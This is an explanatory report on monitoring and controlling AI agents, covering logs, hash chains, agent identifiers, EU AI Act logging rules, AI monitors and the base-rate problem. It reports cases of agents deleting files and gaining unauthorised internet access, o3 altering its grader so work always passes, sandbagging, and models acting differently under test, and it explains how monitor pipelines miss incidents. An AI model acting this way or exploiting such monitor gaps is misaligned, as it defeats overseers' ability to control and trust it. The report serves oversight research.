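# Monitoring Advanced AI and Keeping It Under Human Control

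## What monitoring and control mean, and why learning systems are hard to observe

Monitoring an AI system means collecting and examining evidence of what it does to notice problems. Control is the power to start, limit, redirect or stop its actions. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because people now run them as agents that receive a goal and work through many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. An AI model is harder to monitor than the software and machinery engineers have monitored for decades, because nobody wrote the rules it follows, its behaviour can change after release, and it can produce work faster than anyone can read it.

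### What an owner knows by morning

In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (2026), Choi describes an experiment with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Choi gave the agent an empty code repository and full access, and asked it to build a design tool from scratch. It ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Text files defined the specification, the milestones and the conditions for calling the job done. After each milestone, the agent ran automated tests and fixed any failures before continuing. It also recorded its decisions, the reasons for them and the known faults in a status file, which Choi calls an "audit log", so that the user could leave for hours and still follow the work.

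By morning the owner of such an agent has the program, the test results, the status file and perhaps the transcript, which is the full record of the run's instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results. This is a lot of evidence, but it has gaps. The tests cover only the faults someone thought of. The status file is the agent's own account of its work. The code shows everything the agent built, but reading it at 500 lines an hour would take the owner 60 hours.

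Choi could have thrown a bad result away, because the repository held nothing else. Owners whose agents can reach valuable files have fewer options. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), found that one model's accidental deletions mostly happened when it had full access and no sandbox (a walled-off environment). *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which would have left even an owner who was watching little chance of stopping it.

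### Monitoring, oversight and control

An owner who reads the status file is monitoring. Oversight is monitoring plus the authority to question, correct or escalate what is found. A reviewer who can reject the code has that authority, unlike an analyst who can only read the logs. A permission setting that confines the agent to one folder is a form of control, and it works even if nobody is monitoring. A stop button is also a form of control, provided someone can reach it in time.

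Laws and standards use "control" and "oversight" loosely. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed the literature and distinguished the two by timing and function. They define control as operating before or during an action to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterward, or through policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid future ones. A car's fuel injection, for example, has control without live oversight because it runs too fast for a human to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand. Oversight without control is more limited. An alarm cannot prevent a failure unless someone can then halt the system, so Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight always needs control.

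The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector. A manager can describe the inspector as outside oversight of the line or as a control inside one larger system. They accept either description, as long as the firm documents who does what and what the arrangement is supposed to catch.

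Users of coding agents shift between these arrangements as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its agent Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for trouble. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. Long unattended stretches were still unusual. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

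Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start further back and ask what people want control for. They define being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving out goals that would come about anyway: nobody controls the sunrise. On their account a person, firm or state needs four things for this:

- the ability to set goals and to change them;
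- a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention;
- "requisite variety", a term of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for having enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances the environment produces;
- subordinate parts whose own goals fit the larger ones.

That capacity includes speed. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater is. An owner who checks on a 25-hour run only once has a similar problem.

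Control in this sense always belongs to a particular person or group, at a particular level. An owner with good backups can lose control of an agent for a night and still keep control of the business. A company can also lose control even when its agents follow every instruction, because the staff who understood the code have lost the skill or left. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a stop button or a monitoring tool, but the wider one explains why a working stop button may not be enough.

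### Why nobody can read the behaviour from the code

Chin and colleagues add a condition from older work in cybernetics, that whoever decides on an intervention needs a good model of what they are trying to steer. Conventional software allows this because a programmer wrote the instructions, and another programmer can read them to find out, for example, why a payroll system rounded a figure down.

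Developers of AI models do not write the behaviour. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, they build a neural network, a set of simple processing units in layers, and let it learn from examples. Each connection between units has a strength, the weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up and passes on a result. To train a language model, a program feeds it text with the next word hidden, and the network assigns a probability to every candidate. A number L, the loss, measures how wrong it was. The program then works out, for every weight w, how L would change if w moved slightly, and adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

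w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this over enormous amounts of text. In later rounds, developers train the model on chosen examples and on scores for its answers or actions.

The code that runs the finished model is short and consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. The difference between a model that reliably tests its work and one that fakes the results is in the weights, which are billions of unlabeled numbers. Someone who has all the weights can run the model to see what it does with a given input, but can't read through them and list what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting models' internals, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes them as poorly understood.

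### Three kinds of learning

Developers set a model's weights by training it on their own machines, and they can test the result before releasing it to customers. Most developers then leave the weights unchanged. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and notes that most agents therefore run on frozen models.

A model whose weights are frozen can still change its behaviour within a task. Its output depends on its context, the text it is given, and as an agent works, that text grows to include error messages, file contents and corrections from the user. Many systems also save notes in an external memory and feed them back in later tasks. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), researchers gave agents with frozen weights a memory built from verdicts on their past work and corrections to it. With the model Mistral Large, success on a single trial reached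 2.6 times that of a baseline that looked things up in a fixed store of documents. The memory also enabled agents to solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Checking that the model file was identical to the one that had passed its safety tests would not have revealed this improvement, nor would it reveal a deterioration.

Memory of this sort is very useful to an overseer because people can read and edit it, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out, and can move it from one agent to another. Moving it can spread bad lessons as easily as good ones.

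Updating a model after release changes its weights. A developer may train the model further and swap in a new version, or a system may adjust its weights while in use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents that combine context with weight updates after deployment, an approach still found mainly in research. Weight updates undermine earlier evidence most directly, because the model that was tested is no longer the one in use. Slower shifts, which engineers call drift, can have the same effect without any announcement.

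### Where observation fails

Opaque internals cause a kind of error that adding reviewers will not fix. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who miss a mistake because they are fallible from reviewers who miss it because they do not understand that type of failure. A second reviewer helps in the first case, but in the second, extra reviewers will miss the mistake for the same reason.

Evidence about a learning system becomes outdated as the system changes, and it may not have been very good to begin with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

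Requiring a person to approve each action becomes less practical as a system acts faster and takes more actions. On Anthropic's interface for developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of approving every step as the number of steps grows. Even when people do approve actions, their approval may provide little oversight. Manheim and Homewood argue that watching a model change code in a complex system in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the system's developers often do not know what a change will do. Automated tests and formal proofs work better in such cases.

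The remaining difficulty is that a system may behave differently when someone is watching. Volkswagen programmed its engines to cut emissions only during tests, so for years the test results were accurate but did not show what the cars emitted on the road. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often. They can do this without anyone having programmed them to. If a model behaves differently in tests, running more tests of the same kind only adds to a biased sample.

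### From record to remedy

Keeping an agent under human control takes five steps, and the overnight run shows what each involves:

1. Record. Something outside the agent's reach keeps the transcript, the changed files and the permissions in force.
2. Detect. A monitor, which is an automated reviewer and usually itself an AI model, scores the record for signs of trouble.
3. Judge. A person, or a system with delegated authority, decides whether the flagged action was really harmful.
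4. Intervene. Somebody blocks the action, stops the agent, or restores the files.
5. Learn from failure. The owner finds out what went wrong and changes the permissions, the monitor or the model.

The first four steps expand Chin and colleagues' loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. After-the-fact oversight is useful at the fifth step because, as Manheim and Homewood note, it can stop a failure from recurring and warn other firms, even when it comes too late to help the original victim.

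Each step depends on the one before it, so losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the records cover 90% of harmful actions, the monitor flags 80% of those, the reviewer confirms 80% of the flags, and the intervention arrives in time in half of the confirmed cases. The arrangement then prevents only about 29% of the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), even though each step succeeds at least half the time. In this example, speeding up the intervention would help much more than improving the monitor.

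### Is advanced AI unmonitorable?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On monitorability of AI* (2024) that it is impossible to monitor advanced AI well enough to predict some of its capabilities before they appear. Many of his reasons are stronger versions of the ones above. Machines act faster than people can react, and there may be far too many of them to watch. A system that knows it is being observed may deceive its observers, or cooperate until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "treacherous turn". New abilities that no one thought to test for can also emerge.

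In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even knowing its final goals. He reasons that a person who could always predict the system's choices could make the same choices, and would then be just as smart.

"Monitorability" ordinarily means the degree to which a monitor can catch a system's misbehaviour from the available evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) applies the term to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. In this case, monitorability concerns whether a monitor can use the text to tell if the model is taking dangerous actions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats monitorability as something to measure. In one type of test, researchers alter an agent's input, check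 whether its behaviour responds, and then check whether a monitor can infer the matching change in its reasoning.

Yampolskiy's definition is much more demanding. For a system A with possible inputs I and a set U of potential advanced capabilities, monitorability is a mapping M(A): I → P(U), where P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. This means the monitor has to predict, for every input, which combination of capabilities will appear. Monitorability counts as high only if these predictions are accurate for all inputs. Even if that is impossible, a monitor might still notice when an agent is deleting files, and might catch most such cases in time.

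Computer scientists who verify ordinary software have an exact version of this point. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), by Aceto and colleagues, which Yampolskiy cites, treats monitorability as belonging to a particular property of a system's behaviour, and allows it to be complete or partial. For example, an agent might have a rule never to delete a file outside its own folder. No finite record can prove that the agent will always keep this rule, but a single forbidden deletion proves that it has broken it. A monitor can therefore catch every breach but can never certify the agent. The comparison is limited because it assumes a complete record and a rule that someone can state exactly, unlike "never deceive the user".

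Impossibility results about control need similar care. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, lists the uncontrollability of AI with the qualification "under degenerate conditions". Yampolskiy's *On monitorability of AI* still has a section on what remains possible, including full logs and AI systems that check one another, and it calls continuous monitoring after deployment "crucial".

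The value of partial monitoring depends on how much harm a missed mistake could do. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, as judged by its own model. Finding a mistake the next morning may well be good enough for the rest, but it is too late for the irreversible actions, which number nearly 8,000 in that sample. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest where one miss would be catastrophic and the system may be choosing what to hide, because a monitor's success rate on ordinary mistakes is then weak evidence that it would catch the catastrophic one. Manheim and Homewood put the burden on the developer, who must name the risk, explain how the chosen method could fail, and argue that it is sufficient for that risk. They say that no existing method is sufficient in some deployments.

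## Logs, traces and identifiers

A monitor can flag only what someone has arranged to record. A log is a time-stamped list of events. A trace links the events of one run so a reader can follow it from request to result. An identifier ties the run to a particular agent and, through the agent, to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Engineers have long used logs and traces for ordinary software. Identifiers for agents are newer, and many of the schemes are still proposals.

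### What there is to record

Each part of the system can record different information. The server that runs the model can store the prompt, the model version and the chain of thought. The software that passes the model's requests to tools can store each tool call, its result, the permissions in force and any human approval. The operating system can list the files that changed, and a network gateway can list the addresses the agent contacted and how much data it sent.

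These records are more useful when they overlap. If an agent makes one tool call to run a script that changes 200 files, the tool log has a single line for the call, and only the operating system's log shows the 200 changes.

Often no single party holds all the records. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a deployer, the organisation that runs an agent for users, can generally see all the agent's inputs and outputs. The provider of a tool sees only the requests to that tool. The same paper suggests also logging changes to the agent itself, such as updates to its weights. If a system learns after release, investigators can use those entries to check whether it changed between passing its tests and causing a problem.

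### A worked example

In this invented example, a shop owner asks an agent to correct a price and email the price list to a supplier. All the log entries share a run number, and each one includes the number of the step that led to it. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different fingerprint.

| Step | Follows from | Time | Event | Details |
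|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 09:14:02 | Request | Set item 114 in prices.csv to €18 and email the file to Dana. Model version 4.1. The agent may edit the shop folder, and may send email after approval |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:05 | Reasoning | The price needs correcting before the file goes out |
| 3 | 2 | 09:14:06 | File read | prices.csv, fingerprint a41f |
| 4 | 3 | 09:14:09 | File edit | Item 114 from €16 to €18, new fingerprint 7c02 |
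| 5 | 1 | 09:14:11 | Contact search | Two results for "Dana": Dana Reyes and Dana Roth |
| 6 | 5 | 09:14:15 | Approval request | Draft email to Dana Roth with prices.csv |
| 7 | 6 | 09:14:19 | Approval | Owner clicks "approve" |
| 8 | 7 | 09:14:20 | Email sent | To Dana Roth, attachment fingerprint 7c02 |

The owner can confirm from this trace that the agent changed the price and that the email carried the corrected file, because the fingerprints in steps 4 and 8 match. The owner can also see that the email went out only after approval. If it went to the wrong Dana, the mistake happened between steps 5 and 6, when the agent chose between two names.

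The trace does not record why the model picked Roth. A reasoning entry at that point would help, though a model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice. The owner clicked four seconds after the request for approval, which suggests but does not prove that the owner barely looked. The log also does not show which Dana the owner meant.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) warns that a run can finish with a clean status code after the agent calls the wrong tool or works from stale data. A log of technical errors would not reveal such a failure. AAIF also describes an agent at the company Port of Context that kept failing late in its runs because it pulled in so much raw text that it hit a usage limit. The failures seemed to come from an unreliable tool or a weak model until someone counted the tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

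The "follows from" column is often the hardest to fill in. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards, found that MCP tool calls are scattered across separate logs for each tool, with no unified trail back to the user's request. A call also carries no verifiable reference to the consent that authorised it. In the example, an investigator would find an approval and an email one second apart and have to infer that one led to the other.

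### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A log like the status file from Choi's overnight run is weak evidence, because the agent could overwrite it, by accident or on purpose. In a safer design, the software around the agent immediately sends each entry to a separate machine, using credentials that allow adding entries but not changing or deleting them. The agent never holds those credentials.

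A hash chain makes later changes detectable. For each new entry eᵢ, the logging software computes a fingerprint from the entry together with the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the fingerprint function and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. Anyone who alters step 4 of the example changes h₄ and therefore every fingerprint after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute those fingerprints, so the chain protects the log only if someone else keeps a copy of the latest one. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system, AuditableLLM, that applies this method to a model's update history, with an entry for each round of fine-tuning or unlearning.

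Hash chains don't help with events that the logging software missed or recorded wrongly. A trusted execution environment can help with part of this problem. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner, and it can prove to an outsider which code is running. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that it will run a hijacked agent just as it would run a sound one.

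### What an identifier carries and who issues it

A log mainly helps whoever holds it. A website that receives harmful requests from someone else's agent has only its own logs of the exchange and may not know whom to contact. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that the law will have to establish which AI did what and connect each action to the humans most able to control it.

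*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The model's name is not enough, because the user's instructions, an attacker or a malfunction can make two sessions with the same model behave very differently. Each ID would contain a unique string, which could combine a code for the system with a code for the instance, and a set of attributes or links to them. For a first version, the paper suggests that the attributes include the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any other instances that created this one or were created by it.

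In Chan and colleagues' design, the deployer issues the ID, since it runs the system and can usually tell when a new instance starts. The recipient must check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures address the first two problems, and standards that bind a signed record to a piece of content could address the third. The recipient must still decide whether to trust the issuer, and even a genuine ID can contain mistakes. They noted that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

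Their example of tracing involves scam phone calls. A user tells an agent to run the scam, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly with several different deployers. The tracing would go as follows:

1. The telephone company receives each sub-agent's ID and stores it with the record of the call.
2. Victims complain, and the company passes the records to the police.
3. The police contact the deployers named in the IDs, with a warrant if they need the deployers' logs.
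4. The IDs link each sub-agent to the agent that created it, and that agent's deployer can identify the user.

The police might succeed without IDs by tracing internet addresses, and Chan and colleagues concede that in this case IDs may only save time. Scammers could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs or run the agents themselves. The telephone company could refuse to connect agents without IDs, but it would need a reliable way to recognise an agent. Because criminals may steal or misuse IDs, Chan and colleagues say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

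An agent's ID need not reveal the user's name to everyone who sees it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) separate the ID from "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to someone with good grounds for asking, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

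They also propose certificates for claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. The history of website certification is discouraging. TRUSTe certified privacy policies that it often had not checked, and one study they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than others.

### Which standards exist

Some of the necessary parts are already in use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing a password, and a newer extension can record the user and the agent separately in the token that grants access. SPIFFE gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking properties of the program and its machine. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production and report that the company Block uses it with OAuth.

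These standards work best when a person authorises one agent to use one service. If agent A passes work to agent B, which passes it to agent C, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised C's action. Each handover is supposed to narrow the agent's permissions, but Otsuka and colleagues found that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software cannot check that they were narrowed.

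A2A, a protocol agents use to exchange tasks, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. An agent using A2A publishes a card describing its skills and how to connect to it. The publisher can sign the card, but no third party vouches for its contents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that existing protocols, including A2A, still leave a gap in legal attribution.

Standards for tracing a chain of agents are at an earlier stage. Participants at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, discussed the traceability of delegation in a "Birds of a Feather" session, according to Flanagan (2026) in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* The IETF uses such sessions to explore a subject, often before deciding whether to form a working group. An individual draft on authenticating agents still had "TODO Security" in place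 of a security analysis when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April.

In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but as a blog post, not a standard. In August, the official Doug Cossa said the federal government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

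The instance IDs that Chan and colleagues describe are still a proposal. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale.

Many companies do not use the existing standards. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, no one can tell them apart in a service's log of key use.

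A service that could identify every agent perfectly would still have to decide what each one may do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. An agent that an attacker has hijacked through text it reads still presents valid credentials, so the service also has to look at what the agent is trying to do.

### What developers document

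*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent deployed general-purpose agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Ten of the 30 provided detailed traces of their actions with visible chain of thought. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool calls. Twelve of the 30 offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reached their limit. For many business agents, public information did not show whether customers could monitor individual runs.

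Outsiders had less information about the agents. Seven agents published the stable technical details that websites need to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary browser traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which let websites check where they came from. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

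These figures measure documentation, and a developer may keep full logs on its own servers without saying so publicly. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour experimentally, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The Index describes the market as of 31 December 2025, so it misses anything developers have added since. It is still a fair guide to how little a customer or regulator could find out without special access.

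### Retention, cost and privacy

Some harms come to light long after a run ends. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that logs may therefore have to outlast the agent, and that investigators may need to combine several logs if a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory. Many business customers want logs kept briefly or not at all. When the paper appeared in early 2024, some cloud providers already offered language models without logging of inputs and outputs, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

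Detailed logs also cost more to store and take more expertise to analyse. A deployer can save money by keeping summaries or samples of routine work and full records only where the risk is high. In the shop example, it might keep the file changes, approvals and emails for a year but delete the reasoning after a week. That would be cheaper and more private, but an owner who discovered a mistake in the second week would no longer have the reasoning, one of the few clues to why it happened.

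The main objection to these measures is that a detailed log of an agent's activity also reveals a lot about its user. An agent that shops, books medical appointments and answers letters leaves a record of all these activities in one place. *Visibility into AI Agents* acknowledges this and adds that agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through deployers. Governments or the deployers themselves could abuse this access.

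One response is to record less. The paper suggests matching the level of detail in the records to the risk and paying more attention to business use than to personal use. A deployer can also check actions as they happen without recording them, though investigators will then have little to examine afterwards.

Another reply is to restrict access. For example, researchers might receive only statistics, while an investigator would have to show a compelling reason to see a named user's records, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. There is a precedent in financial regulation, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a threshold to link their activity across accounts.

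Restricting access reduces the danger of misuse, but a thief can still steal the records and a government can still demand them. Cryptography can hide what an agent's credentials contain, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the pattern of credential checks still reveals a lot about what an organisation's agents do. Strong privacy requires that nobody can link events across agents and over time, which investigators need to do. Otsuka and colleagues found no current framework that meets both requirements.

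The case for detailed logs is therefore much stronger for an agent that moves a company's money than for someone's personal assistant. Chan and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2024 paper, recommending only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people. They also said that services should still admit systems without an ID.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

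The European Union legally requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that updates a shop's price list would not normally be in this category, but it could be if an employer used it to screen job applications.

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires providers to build these systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The Article does not list prompts, reasoning or tool calls, so what an agent must log depends on its purpose and risks.

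The EU AI Act has more specific logging rules for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must at least log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result under Article 14's human oversight rules.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers to keep the logs they control and deployers to keep theirs for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* summarises. Six months may be too short for the delayed harms described above, but it is far longer than 72 hours.

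None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 calls for log entries during normal operation, automated checks and human interventions. It covers errors, times and, where privacy permits, user IDs, but sets no fixed format. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international one. Companies that follow the finished European standard will be legally presumed to comply. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached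 its final draft and the European one was open for comment.

Even a complete technical log may not show how people contributed to a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy the Article when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. Article 12 does not explicitly require more than this, so regulators may read it more narrowly. But in the shop example, where the log records that the owner approved the email, an investigator would also want to know whether the approval screen had shown that there were two Danas.

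## AI models that review the work of other AI models

The shop owner could read all eight log entries in a minute. A large AI developer's agents produce millions of transcripts, and a single transcript can be millions of tokens long. No staff could read them all, so developers use AI models as monitors to pick out the few that a person should see. Monitors make mistakes, and because serious misbehaviour is rare, most of what they flag tends to be harmless.

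### From transcript to investigation

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes how the company monitored its employees' use of Claude Code. At first, for more than 90% of employees, a monitor checked a sample of at least 10% of the agent's code edits and terminal commands. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed privacy protections the monitor could not yet provide. Each check also included earlier actions from the same run, so the monitor covered more than 10% of all actions.

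The monitor, usually a language model with written instructions on what to look for, then scores each transcript it receives, and software flags any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more bad transcripts but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's monitor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, raised about 10,000 flags a week. A developer that cannot afford to run a large model on everything can screen first with something cheaper, such as a probe that reads the agent's internal activity.

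Next, Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to filter out common kinds of false alarm. The same model summarised the remaining transcripts piece by piece and then summarised the summaries. A researcher read the results, along with about 20 transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags.

If the researcher finds something worrying, they pass it to other staff, who decide how much effort to spend on it. Those staff can undo the damage, search for similar cases, block a repeat or change how the company trains its models. Anthropic is more likely to assign a team to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. Anthropic has not measured how well these investigations work, and it expects they could miss subtle misbehaviour that leaves no clear evidence.

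A real case can be lost at any of these stages. Anthropic's alignment risk update of April 2026 describes two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, so a measure of its recall would count them as caught, but the pipeline brought neither to a researcher's attention. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filter favoured transcripts that matched a list of high-risk scenarios.

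### Offline and real-time review

Anthropic's pipeline works offline, so the agent has already acted by the time the monitor runs. A real-time monitor makes the agent wait for a verdict before acting.

| | Offline monitoring | Real-time monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The verdict comes minutes to days after the action | The agent waits for the verdict before it acts |
| Cost | The developer can check a sample and use a slow, thorough model | The monitor must check every action it guards, and false alarms interrupt work |
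| What it can prevent | Repeats, and lasting harm if someone can undo the action | The action itself |

Short delays and rare errors add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and a real-time monitor needs two seconds for each and wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000. The checks add 33 minutes to the run, and the chance of at least one needless stop is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An offline monitor with the same error rate would only give a reviewer more to read. It would also have better evidence, because it could take into account what the agent did next.

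In its April update, Anthropic calls offline monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions. The agent that deleted 48,000 files would have finished before most offline systems had started reviewing its actions.

Developers have begun to use real-time monitors where they think the danger is greatest. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and Anthropic disclosed the first of these incidents in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company then built for its own tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for some of its training, with changes meant to avoid teaching the model to evade it.

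### The base-rate problem

Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts and 100 of them are bad. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 0.1% of the others. Its filter then keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the monitor | 90 | about 10,000 |
| After the filter | 81 | about 500 |

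The monitor is wrong about only one harmless transcript in 1,000, yet more than 99% of its flags are false. This is because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 100,000 to one. In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Reading all of the monitor's flags at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours. The filter cuts this to roughly 145 hours but misses nine more bad transcripts. The reviewers then have to recognise the remaining 81 bad transcripts among about 500 false alarms, while they get tired and come to expect each new flag to be false.

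Improving recall would barely change the workload. If the monitor caught 99% of bad transcripts instead of 90%, the reviewers would have eight more to read. But if its false-alarm rate fell to 0.01%, they would have about 130 transcripts to read, which would take 33 hours. A developer could use the time saved to lower the threshold for flagging transcripts or to monitor more of its traffic.

The example also assumes that the filter can distinguish the monitor's false alarms from its correct flags. A filter built on a similar model with similar instructions may flag the same harmless transcripts, and would then remove far fewer than 95% of them.

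Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company first searched for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

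Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, far rarer than in the invented example. The search was manageable because internet access leaves obvious traces in a transcript, such as web addresses. An agent that quietly does poor work leaves no comparable trace. Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring, but it tests the search on only four cases.

### How well AI auditors perform

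The arithmetic depends on the recall and false-alarm rate of real monitors. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), a pilot study published in October, measured both. It used MALT, a collection of transcripts from frontier models that the AI evaluator METR had gathered while running its own benchmarks. METR's human reviewers had labelled a subset of the transcripts for misbehaviour, so Hall and Thompson could check the AI auditors' answers against those labels. They reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky actions agents had taken for real users.

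The results differed by type of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to get a high score. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 altered the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass, and every auditor caught the change. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by performing badly on purpose.

| Misbehaviour | Recall of the strongest auditors at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
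| Reward hacking | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | About 80% |

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports detection rates of about 98% for reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging. The sandbagging cases were all synthetic. Researchers typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing those instructions out of its written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without instructions might be easier or harder to catch, so the 80% figure is a rough guide at best.

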